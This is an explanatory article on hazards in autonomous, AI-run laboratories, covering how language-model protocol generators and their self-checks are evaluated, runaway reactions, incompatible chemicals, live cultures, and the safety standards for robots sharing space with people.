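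Evaluations of these protocols seldom score safety separately. *BioMARS 2.0* (2026), which plans experiments for a robotic biologist, scores its protocols out of 100 for scope, accuracy, experimental logic, structure and detail. A protocol that omitted a hazard warning might lose a few points for accuracy or detail but could still score well overall.

### When the model checks its own work

The AutoLabs study tested the effect of having a system review its own protocol before sending it to the robot. It compared 20 configurations, running each ten times on five experiments. The configurations differed in the number of agents (one or several), access to calculation tools, the model used (the reasoning model o3-mini or the non-reasoning GPT-4o), and the type of self-check.

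The team compared each protocol with one that people had written. They scored the steps with F1, which combines the share of generated steps that belonged in the protocol with the share of required steps that appeared. A perfect score is 1. For chemical amounts, they calculated the typical error as a fraction of the range between the smallest and largest amounts in the experiment. The reasoning model made the biggest difference, cutting the error in amounts by 75% with a single agent and 83% with several. The lowest error of any configuration was about 0.03.

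Guided self-checks, in which the model works through seven questions, such as whether the units are consistent, whether waiting times are long enough and whether transfers between plates are correct, improved the steps. In unguided self-checks, the model looks for any mistake, up to five times. These checks reduced the error in amounts by 37% for a single agent without reasoning and by more than half for the other configurations. But they made the steps worse, mainly because the model split one addition of water into several. The total usually stayed correct, but the protocol became less efficient.

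The unguided checks always used the reasoning model, even when the agents that wrote the protocol did not, so the comparison does not show that open-ended review is better at finding wrong amounts. The gain may have come from the stronger model. None of the seven guided questions is about whether a mixture could overheat, give off gas or harm someone. The general instructions include some safe practices, such as capping volatile solvents, but a model can pass every guided check without assessing the experiment's hazards.

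Self-checks are also less reliable for steps that the request doesn't mention. AutoLabs left out the cooling to 25 °C about half the time when the user had not asked for it, and almost never when the user had. A model that omits an unstated step may not detect the omission when it rereads the protocol. An independent reference, such as the instrument descriptions that AutoDNA's coding agent used, strengthens the check. BioMARS 2.0 goes further by using fixed rules instead of a language model to check the order of the steps and the consistency of the numbers.

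A model that judges another model's work can also be too generous. In LABSHIELD, a GPT-4o judge gave GPT-5.2's plans an average of 86.6 out of 100 for feasibility under the safety rules, but only 50.0% of the plans matched what experts would do. Plans written by people averaged 88.4, and 85.4% of them matched. The judge was therefore much less reliable on plans from a model, the kind it would have to check in an autonomous laboratory. Human reviewers can miss errors too, as when an expert working with AutoLabs overlooked missing stirring commands.

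AutoLabs has had only limited physical testing. The robot's software accepted all the instruction files for the first four experiments and had occasional trouble with the fifth. All five experiments ran in a simulation in which the robot's arms stayed still, but only two ran in full on the robot. Those two prepared calibration samples and electrolytes, which required mixing and, for the electrolytes, heating to 40 °C. The other three were chemical syntheses, with reactions run overnight at 60 °C or for up to 150 minutes at 80 °C. The physical runs therefore show that the system can prepare solutions, but not that its protocols for chemical reactions are safe. R&D World also notes that the evaluation covered a single laboratory and instrument.

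### What a score says about a running protocol

A protocol can score well on average and still contain a dangerous error. The expert's version of one AutoLabs synthesis has 21 steps. If a model writes 20 of them correctly and omits one, its F1 is 2 × 20 / (20 + 21), or 0.98, whether the missing step is a final stir or the cooling of a hot reaction. The error in amounts also doesn't distinguish small mistakes from gross ones. A value of 0.03 could mean that every amount is slightly off, or that about one amount in 1,100 is wrong by the full range and the rest are exact.

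The chance that a whole protocol is correct also falls quickly as the number of steps grows. If a model gets each step right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it will write a fully correct 21-step protocol about 65% of the time. Real errors are probably not independent, since one misread concentration can spoil several steps. Many errors are harmless. A laboratory would need to know how often a protocol contains an error that could hurt someone, which none of these benchmarks measures.

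A low score on a multiple-choice safety test is more informative than a high one. A model that cannot identify a hazard from four options is unlikely to mention it unprompted, so a low score is a good reason not to use that model. A high score shows only that the model can draw on the knowledge when a question calls for it. In LABSHIELD, GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet had identical multiple-choice scores, but their safety scores differed by almost ten points.

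Testing protocols on real equipment would give better evidence, but it is slow. *ChemWorld* (2026) points out that samples, instrument access and turnaround time limit how often researchers can repeat a physical experiment under matched conditions. Running generated protocols with water and dyes would be cheaper and would reveal wrong volumes and missing transfers, but not unexpected heat or gas.

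## Runaway reactions, incompatible chemicals and live cultures

A trial run with water and dyes stays cool, but many useful reactions give off heat. If the vessel loses heat as fast as the reaction releases it, the temperature levels off. Otherwise the mixture warms, which speeds up the reaction and releases heat even faster. Chemists call this a runaway reaction, or thermal runaway. It can boil the solvent, burst the vessel or set off a second, more violent reaction.

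### Heat release and heat removal

ESCIS's *Thermal Process Safety* (1993), a handbook from the Swiss chemical industry's safety commission, gives the rule of thumb that a reaction becomes two to three times as fast for every 10 °C rise. Heat release therefore grows exponentially with temperature, while heat removal grows only linearly, because heat flow through the vessel wall is proportional to the temperature difference between the mixture and the coolant.

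Suppose a small vessel sits in a bath at 50 °C and loses 1 watt per litre of mixture for each degree above the bath. The reaction releases 5 watts per litre at 60 °C, and this rate doubles with every 10 °C rise.

| Temperature of the mixture (°C) | Heat released (W per litre) | Heat removed, small vessel (W per litre) | Heat removed, vessel 100 times larger (W per litre) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5 | 10 | 2.2 |
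| 70 | 10 | 20 | 4.3 |
| 80 | 20 | 30 | 6.5 |
| 90 | 40 | 40 | 8.6 |
| 100 | 80 | 50 | 10.8 |

The mixture in the small vessel cools and settles at about 53 °C if it starts at 60, 70 or 80 °C. Above 90 °C it heats up until the reactants run out. A heater that sticks on for a few minutes could push the mixture past 90 °C, and the mixture would then keep heating up even if the heater were switched off.

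The last column describes a vessel of the same shape with 100 times the volume, such as a one-litre flask in place of a 10-millilitre vial. Its surface is about 21.5 times as large, so it has about 4.6 times less cooling surface per litre. Heat release exceeds heat removal at every temperature, and the mixture runs away even without a fault. An agent that scales up a successful protocol by multiplying every volume by 100 would make this change.

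### How hot and how soon

Chemists describe the worst case with the adiabatic temperature rise, which is how much the mixture would warm if none of the heat escaped:

ΔT<sub>ad</sub> = (heat of reaction × concentration) / heat capacity per volume

A reaction that releases 100 kilojoules per mole, run at 1 mole per litre in an organic solvent that takes 1.8 kilojoules to warm one litre by one degree, would warm the mixture by 100 × 1 / 1.8, or about 56 °C, if no heat escaped. At 3 moles per litre the rise would be about 167 °C. Starting from 60 °C, the first mixture would reach 116 °C and the second 227 °C, which is above the boiling point of most common solvents. Water takes 4.2 kilojoules per litre per degree, so the same reaction at 1 mole per litre would warm it by only 24 °C.

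These figures assume that all the reactants are in the vessel when cooling fails. In many procedures the robot can add one of them slowly, so that most of it reacts on arrival. Techniques de l'Ingénieur, a French technical encyclopedia, defines the maximum temperature of the synthesis reaction as the temperature the mixture can reach after a cooling failure, counting only the heat of the intended reaction and assuming that the feed stops at once. This equals the working temperature plus the full adiabatic rise multiplied by the fraction of reactant that has not yet reacted. At 3 moles per litre, if at most 10% of the reactant is unreacted, the rise is at most 17 °C instead of 167 °C.

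Slow addition gives this protection only if the reaction keeps pace with the feed, so running a reaction too cold can be dangerous. ESCIS examined the sulfonation of a nitroaromatic compound, which has an adiabatic temperature rise of about 125 °C. At 90 °C the added reactant accumulated, and a cooling failure would have released its heat of reaction all at once and set off a decomposition. A safety rule that only sets a maximum temperature would have allowed this. At 190 °C little reactant accumulated, but the product itself decomposed too quickly. The best of the three temperatures was 140 °C.

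Decomposition is usually the more destructive stage, and heat from the intended reaction often starts it. According to ESCIS, a typical intended reaction releases about 100 kilojoules per kilogram of mixture, enough for a rise of 50 °C. An undiluted compound with two nitro groups can release 2,000 kilojoules per kilogram, enough for a rise of 1,000 °C.

The time to maximum rate is how long a mixture that loses no heat takes to reach its fastest reaction. ESCIS estimates it as

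TMR = *c* × *R* × *T*² / (*q* × *E*)

where *c* is the heat capacity per kilogram, *R* the gas constant, *T* the starting temperature in kelvin, *q* the heat output per kilogram at that temperature, and *E* the activation energy, which measures how strongly the reaction speeds up with temperature. With *c* = 2,000 joules per kilogram per kelvin, *q* = 1 watt per kilogram at 100 °C and *E* = 100 kilojoules per mole, the answer is 6.4 hours. The same material takes 56 hours from 75 °C and about 20 days from 53 °C. A run that starts on Friday evening and waits for someone to return on Monday morning lasts about 62 hours. Stored hot without cooling, this material could run away overnight from 100 °C and over the weekend from 75 °C.

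ESCIS describes a similar accident at a plant. On a Friday evening, workers left 2.6 tonnes of a molten intermediate unstirred in a heated reactor, expecting to lose about 1% of the product a day. The reactor burst on Sunday evening. The 1% figure came from a laboratory sample that could give off its heat, but the middle of a large, still mass could not.

Small quantities give protection up to a point. ESCIS calculated what would happen at the centre of unstirred spheres of an unstable material with an adiabatic temperature rise of 200 °C.

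| Starting and surrounding temperature | 0.5 kg | 50 kg | 5,000 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 °C | Warms by 0.5 °C | Warms by 13 °C | Warms by 200 °C after 64 hours |
| 100 °C | Warms by 5.8 °C | Warms by 200 °C after 7.4 hours | Warms by 200 °C after 7.4 hours |
| 129 °C | Warms by 191 °C after 0.9 hours | Warms by 200 °C after 0.9 hours | Warms by 200 °C after 0.9 hours |

The half-kilogram sample is safe at 100 °C but runs away within an hour at 129 °C. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2025) similarly concludes that runaway is less likely in shipping containers of about a gallon because they lose heat quickly. Vials that hold a few millilitres lose heat even faster, but their contents can still run away above a certain temperature.

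### What an unattended search adds

The European Commission's *MAHBulletin* (2016), which draws on 90 industrial accidents caused by runaway reactions, lists events that can start such a reaction, beginning with high temperature, high reactant concentration and too little solvent. An optimizer set to increase speed or yield adjusts the same variables. In one of the accidents, the reactor contained 75% monomer instead of the required 50%, and the explosion killed three people.

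The effects of these variables multiply. Suppose a laboratory allows temperatures from 60 to 90 °C and concentrations from 1 to 3 moles per litre. If the reaction rate doubles every 10 °C and is proportional to concentration, going from the lowest settings to the highest raises the heat output 24 times. Each limit may look moderate to the person who approves it, since 90 °C and 3 moles per litre might each be safe separately. A limit on the calculated maximum temperature after cooling failure would rule out the dangerous combinations and leave more useful ones available than tighter separate limits would.

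ESCIS divides the response to an overheating reaction into the time to discover it, the time to act and the time for the action to work. The total must be shorter than the time to maximum rate. A temperature alarm shortens the time to discovery, but if someone has to drive to the laboratory at night, the time to act may be an hour. By then, a reaction that starts at 129 °C in the example above would already have run away.

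An automatic controller can make matters worse if its sensor is in the wrong place. In another accident from the ESCIS handbook, workers had accidentally moved the stirrer too high to touch the liquid, and the two reactants formed separate layers. The thermometer correctly measured the cold lower layer, so the controller turned the steam heating fully on. The rising liquid then reached the stirrer, which mixed the hot reactants, and the reactor's cover ruptured. Many small automated reactors measure the temperature of the metal block that holds the vials, and this reading can stay steady while one unstirred vial overheats.

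Developers have started to build thermal checks into planning software. *Safe-SDL* (2026), which proposes a safety architecture for autonomous laboratories, gives a simulated example in which an AI planner asks to add all of a catalyst at once. The simulation predicts a temperature spike of 300 °C, the software rejects the command, and the planner switches to dropwise addition over 30 minutes. The example names no real reaction, and the accuracy of such a prediction depends on the quality of the reaction data behind it. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes an agent that chose which samples to measure within limits people had approved, but ran no reactions. Its developers suggest adding a chemical-safety agent to assess hazards before people approve those limits, which would matter more once an agent's choices start new reactions.

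### Measuring heat beforehand

Laboratories obtain thermal data by calorimetry, the measurement of heat. The HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, recommends starting with the literature and theoretical calculations but warns that neither replaces testing. Differential scanning calorimetry, a common first test, warms a few milligrams of material at a steady rate and records the heat the sample absorbs or gives off. A decomposition appears as a peak.

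Larger instruments reproduce the planned experiment more closely. A reaction calorimeter runs the procedure in one or two litres, with the intended stirring and rate of addition, and measures the heat output throughout. From this the chemist can calculate how much unreacted material is present at each moment. An adiabatic calorimeter keeps heat from escaping, so the reaction can run away inside it while it measures the heat, gas and pressure that build up.

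ESCIS warns that the "onset" temperature on a scan depends on the instrument's sensitivity and heating rate, so the material may already be decomposing slowly at lower temperatures. Impurities and measurement errors can change a predicted runaway time as much as a temperature shift of several tens of degrees would.

A common screening rule uses TD24, the starting temperature from which a decomposition would take 24 hours to reach its maximum rate. According to *Thermal Risk Assessment in Chemical Processes* by NETZSCH, which sells calorimeters, the runaway risk is low if the maximum temperature after a cooling failure is below TD24. This effectively gives people a day to respond. A laboratory that leaves experiments unattended over a weekend would need a longer margin, such as a limit set at the temperature from which the decomposition takes 72 hours to reach its maximum rate.

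Thermal testing of every mixture cannot keep up with a fast search. At the 4 °C a minute that ESCIS uses in its examples, a scan from 50 to 300 °C takes about an hour, so one instrument running continuously could test about 24 mixtures a day. Liverpool's mobile robot averaged 86 experiments a day. For a single known reaction, a laboratory can test only the extremes of the search space. The most concentrated solution, in the solvent with the lowest heat capacity, gives the largest temperature rise. The coldest setting also needs a test, because slow reactions let reactants accumulate. This shortcut fails when the robot makes a new compound in every run, since each compound may decompose differently.

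### Incompatible chemicals and gas

Some chemicals are fairly safe alone but dangerous when mixed with others. The review *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* gives bleach as an example. It also warns that language models can invent plausible-sounding safety procedures, so an agent's memory is a poor source of information on which chemicals must be kept apart.

Laboratories use compatibility tables to identify chemicals that are dangerous to mix. A table sorts chemicals into groups, such as acids, oxidisers and organic solvents, and for each pair of groups gives the expected result, such as heat, fire or toxic gas. Software can check every transfer in a protocol against the table with very little computing and without errors caused by fatigue.

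Tables of incompatible chemicals usually cover pairs, so they can miss a reaction that needs three ingredients or a trace of metal as a catalyst. They seldom include the temperature or concentration at which a pair becomes dangerous, and they don't list new compounds. Chemists can assign a new compound to a group by its structure, and HSE advises looking for warning signs such as peroxides, nitro groups and carbon–carbon triple bonds, but a molecule may combine several groups that affect each other. Software that treats a missing entry as "no known hazard" will approve mixtures that nobody has studied, so a missing entry should stop the run until a chemist has reviewed the mixture.

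Gas is another danger, because it can burst a closed vessel at a modest temperature. HSE notes that the pressure from a runaway may be a greater hazard than the heat. Suppose a robot seals 5 millilitres of a 1-mole-per-litre solution in a 10-millilitre vial, and the reaction releases one molecule of gas for each molecule of reactant. At room temperature and atmospheric pressure, the gas would fill about 120 millilitres. Confined to the 5 millilitres above the liquid, it adds about 25 atmospheres of pressure unless some of it stays dissolved, and ordinary glass vials are not made to hold that much.

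AutoLabs instructs its agents to cap volatile solvents, which keeps vapour out of the room but can prevent the solvent from cooling the reaction as it boils off. In an open vessel with a condenser, boiling solvent carries heat away and holds the temperature near its boiling point. ESCIS calculates that evaporating about 0.1 kilograms of methanol absorbs the 100 kilojoules that a kilogram of a typical reaction mixture releases. The condenser has to keep working, though, and a power cut may stop it along with the cooling.

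### Small batches, continuous flow and the waste bottle

A laboratory can pump reactants through a narrow tube, where they react as they flow, instead of filling many vials. The 2007 nanoparticle system did this. At half a millilitre a minute, a 5-millilitre tube makes about 5 litres of product in a week, but only 5 millilitres are reacting at any moment. A long, thin tube also has a large surface area for its volume, so it loses heat quickly.

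Flow reactors have their own hazards. The reaction is fastest near the inlet, where ESCIS warns of local overheating, and poor mixing can create hot spots, according to the European Commission's bulletin. Solid can also block the tube. In one of ESCIS's cases, a valve blocked while the pump kept running. The trapped material heated up and decomposed, and the pipe burst. If the mixture leaves the tube before it has finished reacting, the reaction continues in the collecting bottle, which lacks the tube's cooling. An optimizer that shortens the time in the tube to increase output could cause this without a thermometer in the tube detecting it.

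The waste bottle has the same weakness. Liverpool's 688 experiments, at an assumed 10 millilitres each, would leave almost 7 litres of liquid, with about a ninth as much surface per litre as a single vial. A protocol describes what should happen in each vial, but usually not what happens when leftovers from different vials mix, and the optimizer may have changed the solvent or reagent between them. Some combinations react only after a delay. Nitric acid and organic solvents, for instance, can sit together with no apparent reaction and later release enough gas to burst a closed bottle.

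Separate containers for incompatible waste, vented caps, frequent emptying and a record of every addition reduce the risk. Software that tracks reagents in stock could apply the compatibility table to the waste bottle as well as to the vials. Wash stations and shared tubing need the same attention because they may still contain a few drops of the last reagent. Tobias and Wahab recommend that the people who approve an autonomous experiment review the handling, mixing and disposal of materials throughout the project, and safe shutdown after a spill.

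### Why a small culture is not a small hazard

Tobias and Wahab point out that the small quantities used in autonomous laboratories limit most chemical accidents but not the release of a living organism. A chemical reaction ends when its reactants run out, and the adiabatic temperature rise limits how hot it can get, but an escaped microbe can find new nutrients or a new host.

A bacterium that divides every 20 minutes needs 30 divisions, or 10 hours, to become a billion, roughly the number in a millilitre of dense culture. So a spill a thousand times smaller reaches the same population about 10 divisions, or 3 hours and 20 minutes, later. The size of a spill affects how many organisms a person inhales or touches, but it is a poor guide to what happens afterwards.

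The organism determines most of the hazard. Common laboratory strains of *Escherichia coli* and baker's yeast rarely harm healthy people, while some other microbes can infect a person with very few cells. Biologists grade precautions in four biosafety levels, from an ordinary bench with good hygiene to sealed laboratories for the most dangerous pathogens. Choosing the right level depends on knowing what is growing. When software proposes a new gene or variant, its effect on the organism is partly a prediction, as is the behaviour of a new compound missing from the compatibility table. Tobias and Wahab therefore want people to check the biological sequences and the identity of each strain before a run.

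### Droplets and cross-contamination

A liquid-handling robot can spread a culture through the air without spilling any. Droplets form when a pipette tip blows out its last drop and bubbles burst, when a jet hits the liquid in a well, or when a machine ejects used tips or shakes an open plate. A head with 96 tips can release droplets from every tip in one movement. The smallest droplets float for minutes or hours.

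Running transfers in an empty room protects people from droplets only until someone enters. If ventilation replaces the air six times an hour and the air mixes evenly, clearing 99% of the droplets takes about 46 minutes. If a technician comes in to fix a jam five minutes after the last transfer, about 60% are still in the air. Slow dispensing, filtered tips, covered plates, and releasing liquid just above the surface or against the wall all reduce droplets. An optimizer scored on throughput would tend to remove the slower of these protocol settings.

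Droplets also ruin experiments. A typical reaction that copies DNA can end with about a trillion copies in 50 microlitres. A droplet of that liquid a hundredth of a millimetre across carries around 10,000 copies, and a sensitive test can detect just a few. Laboratories prepare samples away from the copied DNA, preferably in a different room, and include blank wells that should give no signal. A single track or robot arm that serves both areas weakens this separation.

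Robots do not contaminate plates with sleeves or breath as people can, but they repeat faulty movements as exactly as careful ones. If a tip drips over the same well on every pass, the fault looks like a consistent result, and the software may choose the contaminated variant for the next round. *Safe-SDL* adds that errors can also arise because an instruction to "maintain sterile technique" covers many habits, including how to clean surfaces and handle tools, and a robot carries out only those that somebody has written as separate operations.

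### Containment around machines, and biological waste

Scientists usually handle hazardous cultures in a biological safety cabinet, which draws air inwards at the front and filters it. Large robots don't fit into a standard cabinet, and moving arms can disturb the airflow. Laboratories therefore build enclosures around the machines, with filtered exhaust and lower pressure inside than in the room. Culture plates still have to reach incubators and instruments elsewhere, and they can fall outside the barrier at any opening or transfer track.

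*Safe-SDL* proposes three layers of protection against contamination. The first consists of filters, ultraviolet light and pressure differences. In the second, software forces cleaning steps between operations and the robots clean themselves. In the third, high readings from particle counters or microbial samples can suspend the work. Ultraviolet light does not reach shadowed surfaces, such as the underside of a robot arm, and microbial samples often need a day or more to grow, by which time a continuous run has moved on.

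A mobile robot that drops a culture plate may drive through the spill and carry it across the laboratory, whereas a person would usually notice and warn others. *PREVENT* (2025), a paper on hazard detection by robotic chemists, explains that the laser scanners and force sensors common on such robots do not detect spills, vials or contaminated gloves on the floor, and that few methods exist for a robot to judge whether it is safe to continue. Cameras can help, though a clear drop of culture on a pale floor is hard to see.

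Someone has to decontaminate an enclosure before an engineer opens it for repairs, and the pressure to restart an expensive machine discourages waiting. *The ADePT framework for assessing autonomous laboratory robotics* calls for formal safety cases and documented limits whenever robots work unattended or share a space with people. A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use. For live cultures, it would need to cover power cuts, which stop the fans and eliminate the pressure difference.

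Organisms on used tips and plates and in waste liquid stay alive until heat or disinfectant kills them. Bacteria that double every two hours in a waste container at room temperature can double 30 times in a 60-hour weekend. Laboratories commonly kill them with pressurised steam or bleach, but both can be dangerous if the waste also contains certain chemicals. Steam vaporises toxic or flammable solvents. Bleach releases toxic gas when it meets acids, ammonia or the guanidine salts in many DNA-purification kits. A robot that purifies DNA and also handles live bacteria therefore needs separate waste lines, and its software must send each liquid to the correct one.

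## Robots, glassware and people in the same room

Separate waste lines and compatibility tables help only while liquids stay in their containers. A robot can drop or break a container, and its moving arm can injure someone. Both can happen at once if an arm carrying a flask of solvent hits a person.

### Fixed arms, enclosed cells and mobile robots

Most laboratory arms stand on a bench or slide along a rail. They repeat movements precisely, but many do not check whether an object is in its programmed position. If a technician puts a rack back a centimetre out of place, the arm may knock a vial over, crush its neck or pour liquid beside it. *The ADePT framework for assessing autonomous laboratory robotics* rates robots on adaptability, dexterity, perception and the complexity of their tasks. Its survey of recent systems found that many still follow fixed paths and have no touch sensors, so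 they cannot detect a slipping vial by contact.

An enclosed workcell puts the robot arm behind walls, usually with an interlock that stops the arm when someone opens the door and works independently of the planning software. This prevents most collisions with people. But a breakage inside can go unnoticed, and vapour from a spill builds up if the ventilation is weak. People also tend to open the door after something has gone wrong, so they may find broken glass and an unknown liquid inside.

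A mobile robot carries an arm from one instrument to another, through aisles that people use. It can collide with someone, block an exit or drop a vessel far from any fume hood. It also parks in a slightly different place each time. If the base is one degree off its intended heading, the end of an arm reaching 80 centimetres is 14 millimetres out of place, which is enough to miss the hole in a vial rack. Liverpool's mobile robot chemist corrects for this by touching a reference cube at each station. The correction works only if nobody has moved the rack relative to the cube.

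### Why glass and powder are difficult

Many robots find objects with a depth camera, which sends out infrared light and calculates distance from the light that returns. Clear glass bends that light and lets most of it through, so the camera may measure the distance to the bench behind a beaker or return no reading. An ordinary colour camera does little better, because a clear beaker looks like whatever is behind it and its reflections shift as the robot moves. Colourless liquids are hard to see for the same reasons, so a robot may not detect that a vial is already full.

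Specialised vision models can now locate transparent glassware. The ADePT survey describes ORGANA, a robotic assistant that used such a model in solubility and electrochemistry experiments, but lists transparent surfaces, clutter and objects that hide each other as persistent problems. Touch sensing can help with some of these problems. In another system, the robot used cameras, force sensors and touch sensors together to correct a vial's path while inserting it.

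A robot that locates a vessel correctly may still grip it badly. A two-fingered gripper holds a smooth flask by friction, and the flask slips when its weight exceeds 2μ*F*, where *F* is the force of each finger and μ the coefficient of friction between finger and glass. A 300-gram flask weighs about 3 newtons. If *F* is 5 newtons and μ is 0.5 for dry glass, the gripper can hold up to 5 newtons. If a film of solvent lowers μ to 0.2, it can hold only 2 newtons and the flask falls. Squeezing harder prevents this but can crack thin glass.

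A dry, coarse powder pours off a spatula, while a fine or damp one sticks to it and then drops in a lump. A robot cannot dispense a set amount by repeating the same movement. One team in the ADePT survey measured how easily different powders flowed, added the measurements to a simulation and trained a robot that weighed powders with milligram accuracy. Other systems rely on the balance alone. A balance does not register powder that lands on the bench, where someone may touch it. It also counts powder that lands on the pan beside the vial, so the vial may contain less than the record shows.

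### How the standards protect people

The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. In 2016 a separate specification, ISO/TS 15066, added detailed guidance for robots that share a space with people. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO 10218 and finds that the new one turns most of this guidance into requirements. Following a standard is not always a legal duty, however. The 2025 edition also drops the term "collaborative robot", because whether people can work beside an arm depends on the whole application, including the tool, the load and the task. For example, an arm that is harmless when empty may be dangerous when it holds a needle.

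The standards describe several ways to protect someone who enters the robot's space. The simplest is a safety-rated monitored stop, called monitored standstill in the 2025 edition. The robot halts before the person can reach it, and a safety function checks that it stays still. In speed and separation monitoring, sensors track the distance to the person, and the robot slows down as the distance shrinks and stops before contact. Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps it too weak to injure. ISO/TS 15066 also covers hand guiding, in which a person leads the arm, for example to teach it a position.

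According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2025 edition requires these functions to meet performance level d on most arms, which corresponds to fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation. Arms that weigh no more than 10 kilograms, push with no more than 50 newtons and move no faster than 250 millimetres a second need only level b, which allows up to one such failure per 100,000 hours. The UR5e, a common laboratory arm, weighs about 20 kilograms, so it must meet level d.

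Under power and force limiting, the highest safe speed depends on which part of the body the robot might hit. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) gives the formula as

*v*<sub>max</sub> = (*F*<sub>max</sub> / √*k*) × √(1/*m*<sub>r</sub> + 1/*m*<sub>h</sub>)

where *F*<sub>max</sub> is the largest permitted force on that part of the body, *k* is its stiffness if it behaves like a spring, and *m*<sub>r</sub> and *m*<sub>h</sub> are the effective masses of the robot and the body part. Suppose the force limit is 140 newtons and the robot's effective mass is 10 kilograms. For a hand with a mass of 0.6 kilograms and a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per metre, the limit is 0.68 metres a second. For a chest with a mass of 40 kilograms and a stiffness of 25,000, it is 0.31. The chest is softer, but it is too heavy to recoil. A hand trapped against a bench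 cannot recoil either, and treating it as immovable lowers its limit to 0.16 metres a second. For this reason the 2025 edition treats trapping separately from a passing blow, with force and pressure limits for 29 regions of the body.

### Working out the distance

Under speed and separation monitoring, the robot must be able to stop before an approaching person reaches it. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, set out the formula from ISO/TS 15066:

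*S*<sub>p</sub> = *S*<sub>h</sub> + *S*<sub>r</sub> + *S*<sub>s</sub> + *C* + *Z*<sub>d</sub> + *Z*<sub>r</sub>

The protective separation distance, *S*<sub>p</sub>, is the smallest gap between a person and the robot that leaves the robot time to stop. *S*<sub>h</sub> is how far the person moves while the robot reacts and stops, *S*<sub>r</sub> is how far the robot moves before it starts to brake, and *S*<sub>s</sub> is how far it moves while braking. *C*, the intrusion distance, is how far part of the body can get into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it. *Z*<sub>d</sub> and *Z*<sub>r</sub> allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

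Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres a second, the speed assumed in the specification, while the robot moves towards her at 1 metre a second. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to stop. In those 0.4 seconds the person covers 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 metres. The robot covers 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 metres while reacting. If it averages half its speed while braking, it covers another 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 metres. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* also uses this simplification. Adding 0.20 metres for intrusion and sensor error brings the total to 1.09 metres, or about 1.1.

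More than half of that distance comes from the person's own movement. Slowing the robot still helps, because a slower robot stops sooner and gives the person less time to come closer. If the robot brakes equally hard at every speed, the formula gives these limits:

| Distance to the person (m) | Highest robot speed (m/s) |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.65 |
| 0.6 | 0.38 |
| 0.36 or less | 0 |

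In an aisle 1.5 metres wide, a robot working at the bench would have to slow down or stop for almost everyone who passed. A laser scanner near the floor can make this worse because it detects legs, and a person's arm can reach well ahead of them. Adding an intrusion distance of 0.85 metres to allow for this reach raises the total separation distance to more than 1.7 metres. *Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing* also includes the tool and anything attached to it in the space that a stopping robot may sweep through, so a long pipette or a flask brings the robot's edge closer to the person.

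Researchers have looked for ways to shorten these distances. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) criticises the usual calculation for assuming that the person walks at constant speed and that the closest approach comes only after the robot has stopped. It proposes a filter on the robot's commands that also accounts for the person's acceleration. Himmelsbach and colleagues use thermal cameras to distinguish people from machines and allow a shorter distance for machines, reasoning that hitting one carries only a financial risk. This reasoning does not suit a laboratory, where one robot might be carrying a solvent and the other an oxidiser. Thermal cameras may also have more trouble identifying people there, because hotplates and ovens give off heat, and lab coats and masks hide some body heat.

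### What the robot is carrying

Distance and force limits protect people from the moving arm, but a tap well below the force limit can still break a flask of acid over someone's hand. The 2025 edition counts the load as part of the application, so a risk assessment should cover the load too. The numerical limits, however, concern force and pressure, and they are the same whether a flask holds water or acid.

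A separation distance also doesn't limit how far a spill can spread. Half a litre of diethyl ether evaporates into about 115 litres of vapour, enough to make about 6 cubic metres of air flammable. Ether vapour is heavier than air and spreads along the floor. In a layer half a metre deep, the flammable mixture could reach about 2 metres in every direction, nearly twice the distance in the example above. A mobile robot's motors and battery are usually within half a metre of the floor.

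A robot that stops quickly can spill what it is carrying. Braking from 1 metre a second in 0.3 seconds tilts the surface of an open liquid by about 19 degrees. In a beaker 8 centimetres wide, the liquid rises 1.4 centimetres at the edge, and sloshing can take it higher. Braking half as hard would roughly halve the tilt but increase the separation distance from 1.1 to 1.7 metres. Capping vessels before moving them avoids this trade-off, except when gas has to escape. A sudden stop can also leave a vial on a hotplate or a reaction with only some of its reagents added, so the heaters and pumps need their own safe response to a stop.

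Hartmann and colleagues list conditions that the 2025 edition excludes, including explosive atmospheres, hygienic applications and mobile platforms. One laboratory might have all three, with solvent vapour, sterile cultures and a robot that drives between them. It is unclear whether the standard covers mobile robots, because they also write that the new definitions extend it to mobile platforms combined with arms.

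### Battery fires and Chemist Eye

Mobile robots carry lithium batteries. A damaged, overcharged or overheated cell can go into thermal runaway, releasing heat and flammable gas. If this happens next to a solvent cabinet or under a tray of vials on the robot, the battery can ignite the chemicals. Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Chemist Eye*, warn that lithium batteries could make a laboratory fire more severe and that a robot may keep working through a fire unless somebody shuts it down. The danger is plausible, but they give no figures on how often such fires happen. Charging robots away from solvents and exits is still a sensible precaution.

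Chemist Eye, a system from the University of Liverpool, uses cameras to monitor a laboratory and can stop or move its robots. Colour and depth cameras locate people, and a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, checks whether each person is wearing a lab coat and whether anyone may have collapsed. Infrared cameras check whether chosen spots, such as a hotplate, exceed a set temperature. If a coat is missing, the system stops the robots and plays a spoken reminder, then messages staff after ten minutes. If someone seems to have collapsed or a spot is too hot, the model receives a map of the room and chooses new positions for the robots.

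The researchers tested the system by replaying recordings from a laboratory with three mobile robots. They staged no fires or medical emergencies, though people knelt or crawled in some recordings to imitate an accident. In the harder of two image tests, with 900 pictures of up to three people, some partly hidden, the best models scored as follows:

| | Hazards detected (%) | Normal cases recognised (%) | Reported total (%) |
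|---|---|---|---|
| Possible collapse | 97.1 | 83.0 | 90.3 |
| Missing lab coat | 86.0 | 90.7 | 86.1 |

The reported 88% accuracy for spotting hazards matches the average of the two totals. The lab-coat total looks too low, since it should be about 88% if the two groups were the same size.

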